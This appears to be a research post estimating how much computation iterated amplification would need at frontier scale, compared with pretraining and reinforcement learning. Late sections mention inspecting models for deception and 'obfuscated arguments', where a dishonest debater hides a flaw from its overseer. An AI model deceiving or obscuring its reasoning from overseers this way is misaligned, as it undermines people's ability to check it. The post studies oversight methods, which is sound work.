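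In 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Developers may again be devoting a larger share of computation to pretraining, but better data or algorithms could also have lowered the loss without extra computation.

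Developers' disclosures are consistent with reinforcement learning using anywhere from a tenth to half of a training run's computation, or somewhat more. In a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, half would be enough for about three billion of the 20,000-token rollouts described above. That's roughly 60 trillion tokens, nearly 500 times as many as OpenAI's agents wrote while working on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Kaplan warns that a limit that applied only to pretraining would lead developers to train smaller base models and use much more reinforcement learning. The two stages are partly interchangeable, so a developer who replaced reinforcement learning with amplification could also choose how much pretraining to do first.

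### Other text that models write for training

Besides generating rollouts, developers use models to write, filter and improve pretraining data. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took computation equal to about 25% of its pretraining budget, although Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. Moonshot used models to create practice environments for Kimi K2, including tasks, tools and grading rules. A developer may also need millions of sample answers to train a reward model.

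Ordinary distillation is common as well. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a larger one, Behemoth. Epoch AI explains that a full count of the computation behind such a model would include training the teacher, running it to produce outputs and training the student. Most published figures cover only the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% as much computation to train, but it couldn't have been made without the teacher.

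Iterated amplification uses the same kind of distillation, except that its teacher is a team of copies of the current model. For a fair comparison, if an estimate for amplification includes every call the team makes, the estimate for the standard route should include its synthetic data, teachers and reward models, which the usual totals leave out.

### How quickly the cost falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now.

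An S-shaped curve fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. In this fit, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, higher on easier benchmarks and lower on harder ones. The results can be used to compare how much training computation models from different years needed to reach the same capability. However, a single capability number doesn't capture a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. For example, Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

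Other estimates are very different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that, when released, reached a given level of capability with the least computation to date. The median rate of improvement across levels is 16-fold a year, while a subjectively weighted average is 60-fold. The paper forecasts 20-fold improvement for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. An earlier paper by Ho and others, which covered pretraining from 2012 to 2023, found threefold improvement a year.

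A low estimate comes from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 each year.

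The choice between these rates makes an enormous difference within two years:

| Estimate | Improvement per year | FLOP needed in two years for what takes 10²⁶ now |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Earlier paper by Ho and others | 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² |

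Part of the disagreement is about what to count. MIRI includes post-training, which improved rapidly between 2023 and 2025, while Patel and Han tested only pretraining. MIRI also measures catch-up progress, meaning how much less computation a later model needs to match an earlier one. Later developers can train on text from stronger models, and the computation figures that MIRI takes from Epoch AI exclude the generation of synthetic data. Some of the apparent efficiency may therefore come from computation done by other developers. However, if the public computation figures for recent Claude models are too high, estimates that rely on them could understate progress.

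Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of a frontier run. Small tests can miss most of an innovation's benefit, because many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

The answer even depends on which text the developer tests on. Magic reports needing 47 times less computation than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to reach the same loss on private code, but only 15 times less on math problems. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reports needing 48 times less on code and 127 times less on math.

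Sixfold a year is a sensible middle value, but it could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The recent fall in OpenAI's loss might mean progress has sped up. Cotra and colleagues estimate a four- to tenfold acceleration, but the models' measured capabilities haven't accelerated to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Developers can use efficiency gains to train stronger models, so frontier runs don't necessarily get smaller. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

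A developer of iterated amplification would benefit from some of this progress too. Because amplification would start from a pretrained language model, better data and architectures would help both routes. Patel and Han's results suggest that data has been the larger source of gains, at least in small models. Improvements to reinforcement learning are less certain to carry over. If they don't, the standard route's advantage could grow while the developer is still working out how to run amplification efficiently.

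## An estimate for amplification at frontier scale

Twelve rounds of amplification could take anywhere from 3% to more than 200% of the computation used in a frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The amount depends mainly on how many questions the model needs, how long each call is and how many times the system repeats a call. Every comparison here assumes that amplification would produce an equally capable model, but nobody knows whether it would.

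### The sum

None of these inputs comes from a frontier-scale run of amplification. They are all assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (N) | 10¹¹ | The model in the earlier examples |
| Rounds (R) | 12 | A twelve-level tree, learned one level at a time |
| Questions per round (Q) | 10⁸ | A guess |
| Subquestions per question (b) | 10 | An illustration |
| Tokens per call (T) | 1,000 or 10,000 | A short answer, or reasoning followed by an answer |
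| Runs of each call (v) | 1 or 10 | No voting, or a moderate amount |
| Tokens trained on per target (S) | 1,000 | The answer without the reasoning |
| Training passes (E) | 1 | The minimum |

Producing the targets takes R × Q × (b + 1) × v × T × 2N FLOP. With 1,000-token calls and no repeats, that is 12 × 10⁸ × 11 × 1,000 × 2 × 10¹¹, or 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on them takes R × Q × E × S × 6N, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

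| Version | Producing targets (FLOP) | Training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short calls | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Long calls | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 27% |
| Long calls, each run ten times | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 265% |

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less computation than the baseline of 10²⁶. With short calls, the developer could produce 1.2 billion answers and train on them using about 1/66 of the computation that the full twelve-level tree would use to answer one question. At the prices Magic gives for its pretraining runs, the three versions would cost about $10 million, $80 million and $750 million.

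These totals leave out human time, failed experiments and the text that each call reads. Reading could easily be the largest item. If every call read a 50,000-token report, and the model processed the report again in training, the reading and reprocessing would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about six times the total for long calls. Sharing one stored encoding of each report across twenty questions would reduce this to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

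### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the long-call version and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per round | 5 million to 1 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Runs of each call | 1 to 19 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Tokens per call | 1,000 to 20,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Rounds | 5 to 36 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
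| Subquestions per question | 3 to 20 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Active parameters | 100 to 450 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Tokens trained on per target, over all passes | 1,000 to 100,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 9.8 × 10²⁵ |

The number of questions has the widest range and the weakest evidence. The low end comes from *SAGE-32B* (2026), which describes training a model on 5 million examples of an AI agent working through multi-step tasks. It calls the method "distillation and amplification", but the teacher was a separate, larger model rather than a team of copies. In the 2018 experiments, direct training of small networks from scratch took tens of millions of correct answers for each puzzle. A pretrained language model would start with far more knowledge, but it would have to learn to answer far more kinds of question.

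The number of repeats could be much higher than in the table. Nineteen votes are enough when each is right 90% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, the twelve-level tree needs about 400, and the total rises to 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as a frontier run. Adding votes would not fix mistakes that all the copies share.

The number of rounds is better constrained, provided that distillation works reasonably well. Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, once worked through an idealized version in which amplification doubles the time a person has to think. He hoped that one person would need at most thirteen doublings, which turn one day into about 22 years, to answer any question another could answer in a day. Thirteen is close to the twelve rounds assumed here, but his version had no distillation, which could lose part of the gain in each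 round. If distillation keeps only a third of the gain, twelve rounds become 36.

The figure for active parameters is probably too low for a frontier model. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. With a model that size, short calls would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, long calls would take 1.2 × 10²⁶, and running the long calls ten times would take 1.2 × 10²⁷. A developer could amplify a smaller model, but it would have to explain how that model reaches the same capability.

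The amount of text the model trains on matters less. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that written-out reasoning is 5 to 20 times as long as an ordinary answer, and that using it for 25 to 50% of the training data captures most of the benefit on tasks where reasoning helps. If a quarter of the targets included 10,000 tokens of reasoning, training would take 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10²³. Producing the targets would still take eleven times as much computation as this longer training.

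Since most of these inputs multiply one another, taking all the low values gives a total below 10²³ FLOP, and taking all the high ones gives more than 10²⁹. Neither combination is likely. It's more useful to set a limit on total computation and work out how many tokens each call can use. With 100 million questions per round and the other inputs unchanged, amplification takes less than 10²⁶ FLOP as long as each call uses no more than about 38,000 tokens, including repeats. That is enough to run a 10,000-token call at most three times. With 450 billion active parameters, the limit falls to about 8,000 tokens, which is too few to run that call once.

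### Three ways to fit amplification into a training run

A developer could amplify a pretrained model instead of giving it reinforcement learning, or do both. The developer could also pretrain a new model for every round. The overhead of each design is its total computation divided by 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount the standard route uses.

| Design | Short calls | Long calls | Long calls, each run ten times |
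|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces reinforcement learning that took half the run | 0.53 | 0.77 | 3.1 |
| Replaces reinforcement learning that took a tenth of the run | 0.93 | 1.17 | 3.5 |
| Added to the standard route | 1.03 | 1.27 | 3.6 |
| New pretraining for every round | 10.8 | 11.1 | 13.4 |

Replacing reinforcement learning could save computation, because both methods generate a lot of text and the developer no longer pays for one of them.

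But this design is the most demanding one for amplification, because the amplified team would have to teach even skills such as coding through its own answers, although a program can often check code directly. A developer would probably keep reinforcement learning for code and mathematics, and use amplification for work that no program can check.

The added design is therefore the more realistic one. It would hardly change the total with short calls, while long calls run three times would bring the overhead to about 1.8. With 450 billion active parameters, even a single run of each long call would bring the overhead to 2.2.

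Judging every call with a language model can add little computation in a small experiment but a great deal in an amplification run. *IterSynth* (2026) trained a search agent with reinforcement learning and had a language model judge both of the agent's roles on every turn. Over 100 training steps, the judge made about 128,000 calls and processed 1.92 billion tokens. This would have cost about $192 at a low public price, a small fraction of the cost of the training itself, and the judging raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. But if a judge as large as the main model used the same 15,000 tokens per judgment on all 13.2 billion calls in the amplification run, it would use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the long calls themselves.

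If a developer pretrains a new model for every round, pretraining accounts for almost all of the computation. The table assumes that each pretraining run takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that the first round uses the original model, so there are twelve pretraining runs in all. A developer might pretrain a new model each round if each model had to be larger than the last, or if the amplified answers worked much better as pretraining data. Forethought describes pretraining on such answers as a way around a shortage of high-quality text.

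If the aim is only to stop unwanted habits from building up, the developer can return to the same pretrained weights at the start of each round. The model must then relearn all the earlier targets. Over twelve rounds, it trains on 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 stocks of questions instead of 12, which takes 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute for one new pretraining run.

Training is also only part of the computation a model uses over its lifetime. According to Forethought, commercial frontier models apparently use more computation in serving customers than in training. Amplification wouldn't add to the computation needed to serve the distilled model. If training and serving used equal amounts, doubling the training computation would therefore raise the lifetime total by half.

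### Elapsed time

With 25,000 H100 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 116 days at the speed assumed earlier. But chips compute more slowly when they generate text, perhaps at only a twelfth of that speed. The table gives total times for the long-call version, assuming reinforcement learning normally takes a tenth of the computation.

| Design | Days at full speed | Days if generation runs at a twelfth of the speed |
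|---|---|---|
| Standard route | 116 | 148 |
| Amplification replaces reinforcement learning | 136 | 472 |
| Amplification added | 147 | 515 |
| New pretraining for every round | 1,281 | 1,618 |

If generation is this slow, the added design has an overhead of about 3.5 in chip time, compared with 1.27 in operations. The two figures differ because pretraining, which makes up most of the standard route, runs at full speed, while nearly all the computation in amplification goes into generating text.

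A twelfth of full speed is probably too pessimistic, because in amplification the chips can work on other questions instead of waiting for the slowest attempt in a batch. But even at a quarter of full speed, the long calls would add about four months.

With short calls, amplification adds four days at full speed or about five weeks at the slower rate. Running each long call ten times adds ten months at full speed or ten years at the slower rate. A developer with 100,000 chips could divide all these times by four.

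The rounds add little unavoidable delay. At ten tokens per second, eleven 10,000-token calls in a row take about three hours, so twelve rounds involve less than two days of waiting. Checking adds 24 days if it takes two days per round and training has to wait for it. Forethought expects that each round could be much shorter than the gap between major pretraining runs. In the long-call version, a round takes between three days and a month.

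New pretraining is much harder to speed up. If each run depends on answers from the model before it, the twelve runs have to happen one after another. Even with 100,000 chips, they would take over ten months. If the runs didn't depend on those answers, the developer could reuse the first pretrained model.

Very long tasks could favor amplification. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah said he expects that reinforcement learning may use attempts lasting "a week or a month at most", but not a year. If every update waited for fresh attempts that took a week, the 8,000 updates in R1-Zero's training would take more than 150 years, so developers would have to use far fewer updates or much older attempts. Twelve rounds of amplification with week-long calls would take 24 weeks if all the subquestions could run in parallel, or two and a half years if they had to run one after another. Each call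 might also be much shorter than a week, because amplification splits the task.

### From overhead to delay

Suppose a developer can't increase its budget. It then has to wait until better algorithms bring the more expensive method within reach. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the wait in months is

12 × log(overhead) / log(6)

Twice the cost means a wait of about 5 months, and ten times the cost means about 15. The answer depends heavily on the rate of progress:

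| Improvement per year | Overhead of 1.27 | Overhead of 2 | Overhead of 3.6 | Overhead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 4 months | 13 months | 24 months | 43 months |
| 3 times | 3 months | 8 months | 14 months | 25 months |
| 4.2 times | 2 months | 6 months | 11 months | 19 months |
| 6 times | 2 months | 5 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 16 times | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |

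The 4.2 comes from *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, which multiplies a threefold yearly gain from algorithms by a 1.4-fold gain from hardware. The other rates are estimates of algorithmic progress alone.

If progress is sixfold a year, a team with a six-month lead could accept an overhead factor of up to 2.4 without falling behind. If progress is threefold, the limit would be 1.7. Faster progress raises the limit because the same budget soon buys much more.

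This conversion assumes that amplification reaches the same capability as the standard route, that new algorithms help both equally, and that the developer could use extra computation as soon as it could afford it. The last assumption fails for twelve pretraining runs done in sequence. Their overhead of about 11 corresponds to a wait of 16 months, but on 25,000 chips the runs would take more than three years.

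A company with spare money could avoid the wait by renting more chips. An extra $80 million for the long-call version would be a small expense for a company the size of Anthropic. Even $750 million might be acceptable if the method made the model much safer, although slow generation could make either figure several times larger.

The overhead would be difficult to measure in advance. Like the improvements Davidson discusses, amplification could look much better in a large run than in a small test, or much worse if errors build up on harder questions. Kaplan says developers can use the loss in pretraining to forecast a model's strength. Amplification has no comparable measure yet, so its first large run would be riskier than another pretraining run.

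### What researchers expected

Hubinger judged in 2020 that iterated amplification should be affordable to train if advanced AI were used mainly for "highly-cognitive tasks" such as general decision-making, but that it would probably not be competitive for tasks such as fine motor control. His judgment depended on whether imitation could give the model a rich enough signal to learn efficiently.

Amplification has the advantage of a richer training signal, since a 1,000-token target corrects a thousand predictions, while eight pass-or-fail attempts provide at most eight bits. But many of those predictions may be about wording rather than substance. If the model learned ten times less from each answer than the estimate assumes, it would need a billion questions per round, and the long-call version would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether Hubinger's condition is met therefore depends mainly on the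 number of questions, the least certain input in the estimate.

The version of amplification Hubinger assessed also includes safety checks. Whenever the model that produces the targets changes, the amplified team inspects the new model for deception or other dangerous behavior. If the team answered a million questions per inspection, all twelve inspections would take 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the computation spent on long calls. But if each round had an even chance of passing and the developer had to redo it after each failure, the expected total computation would double. Hubinger warns that models might almost never pass the check if training doesn't make them transparent enough to inspect.

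He also considers training the model directly on the team's safety judgments. This would make passing more likely but require many more judgments. If the team made one judgment for every target, and each took as much work as the target, the judgments would add another 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The overhead of the added design would rise from 1.27 to about 1.5, which would be worthwhile if it prevented even one failed round in four.

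Another of his proposals trains the model to win the team's approval rather than to imitate its answers. Hubinger suggests this could be more efficient because evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. In the transit example, though, having a full team score eight attempts took about nine times as much computation as imitation. The model would have to learn from about a ninth as many questions to make up the difference.

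In an early online discussion, Shah suspected that Christiano would call amplification plausibly competitive with reinforcement learning on a fixed reward function, because the extra human effort could be a small part of the total. But Shah thought the comparison would be very hard to predict if developers trained systems in a completely different way, as with language models like GPT-2.

Developers have since done both, pretraining language models and then using reinforcement learning. In the first two designs, amplification starts from the same pretrained model as the standard route, so only the training after pretraining needs comparing. For that stage, the estimate mostly supports the view Shah attributed to Christiano, as long as the developer doesn't need many repeats. Human effort also looks manageable if a few tens of thousands of examples are enough to train the coordinator, though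 that number comes from simple puzzles.

Shah also thought a model could eventually match a person by training on enough of that person's answers, but he expected it to be much more efficient to alternate between producing better answers and learning from them. This is a reason to expect amplification to beat plain imitation of people, but no one now trains a frontier model by plain imitation.

His team has since moved toward debate, a related method in which AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that debate now accounts for most of Google DeepMind's work on helping weak overseers supervise strong models. The team hasn't yet published that experimental work. It may have changed focus for reasons other than cost, so the change is only weak evidence about whether amplification is affordable.

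### If real work doesn't divide neatly

Many skeptics doubt that open-ended work can be split efficiently. In the early discussions, one critic imagined a tree of people with average mathematical ability, each working for no more than an hour, and said he would be rather surprised if they proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He saw no way for iterated amplification to compete with other AI while remaining aligned.

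Teams of AI agents have since done remarkable mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes proof. But each agent was far better at mathematics than an average person, and Lean could check the results. The critic's doubt applies more strongly to planning a transit system or choosing a research direction, where a worker may need to understand most of the problem before contributing.

Amplification would still be feasible with some of that inefficiency. Suppose open-ended questions need twice as many levels and twice as many subquestions per question. The full tree would then have more than 10¹⁹ times as many nodes, but the amplification run would need only about four times as much computation, or 10²⁶ FLOP with long calls. But a run for a tree with 1,000 levels, at one level per round, would take about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and last eight years even if each round took only three days.

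A bad split can also make a problem harder. Shah and Farquhar describe "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy problem into many hard subproblems so that its opponent can't find the flaw. An honest coordinator could do something similar by mistake. The tree would then grow, and the model would train on questions harder than the original. For debate, their team proposes letting the opponent give probabilities for the claims instead of picking one to challenge. In amplification, the coordinator might similarly ask how confident each helper is. However, in the team's fact-checking experiments, showing people an AI's reasoning and confidence along with the evidence it found could make them trust it too much, although the evidence itself helped them do much better.

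The estimate is most vulnerable to subquestions that the model can't learn to answer in one call. If a tenth of the subquestions in every round were like this, and each question had ten subquestions, about two-thirds of all targets would include at least one bad reply. Extra votes wouldn't help, and a larger model might not either. The developer would have to split the questions another way or leave them to a team that works at length each time, which loses the benefit of distillation.

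Even if amplification works, it has to do better than other uses of the same computation. *Scale or Reason?* compared training models on long reasoning with training larger models on ordinary answers. With equal computation for training and use, the larger models were at or near the best trade-off in most of the settings tested. This result may not apply to amplification, because the models tested were small and learned from a fixed teacher, while amplification improves its teacher every round. But a developer could instead use the 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for more pretraining, which has much more predictable results.
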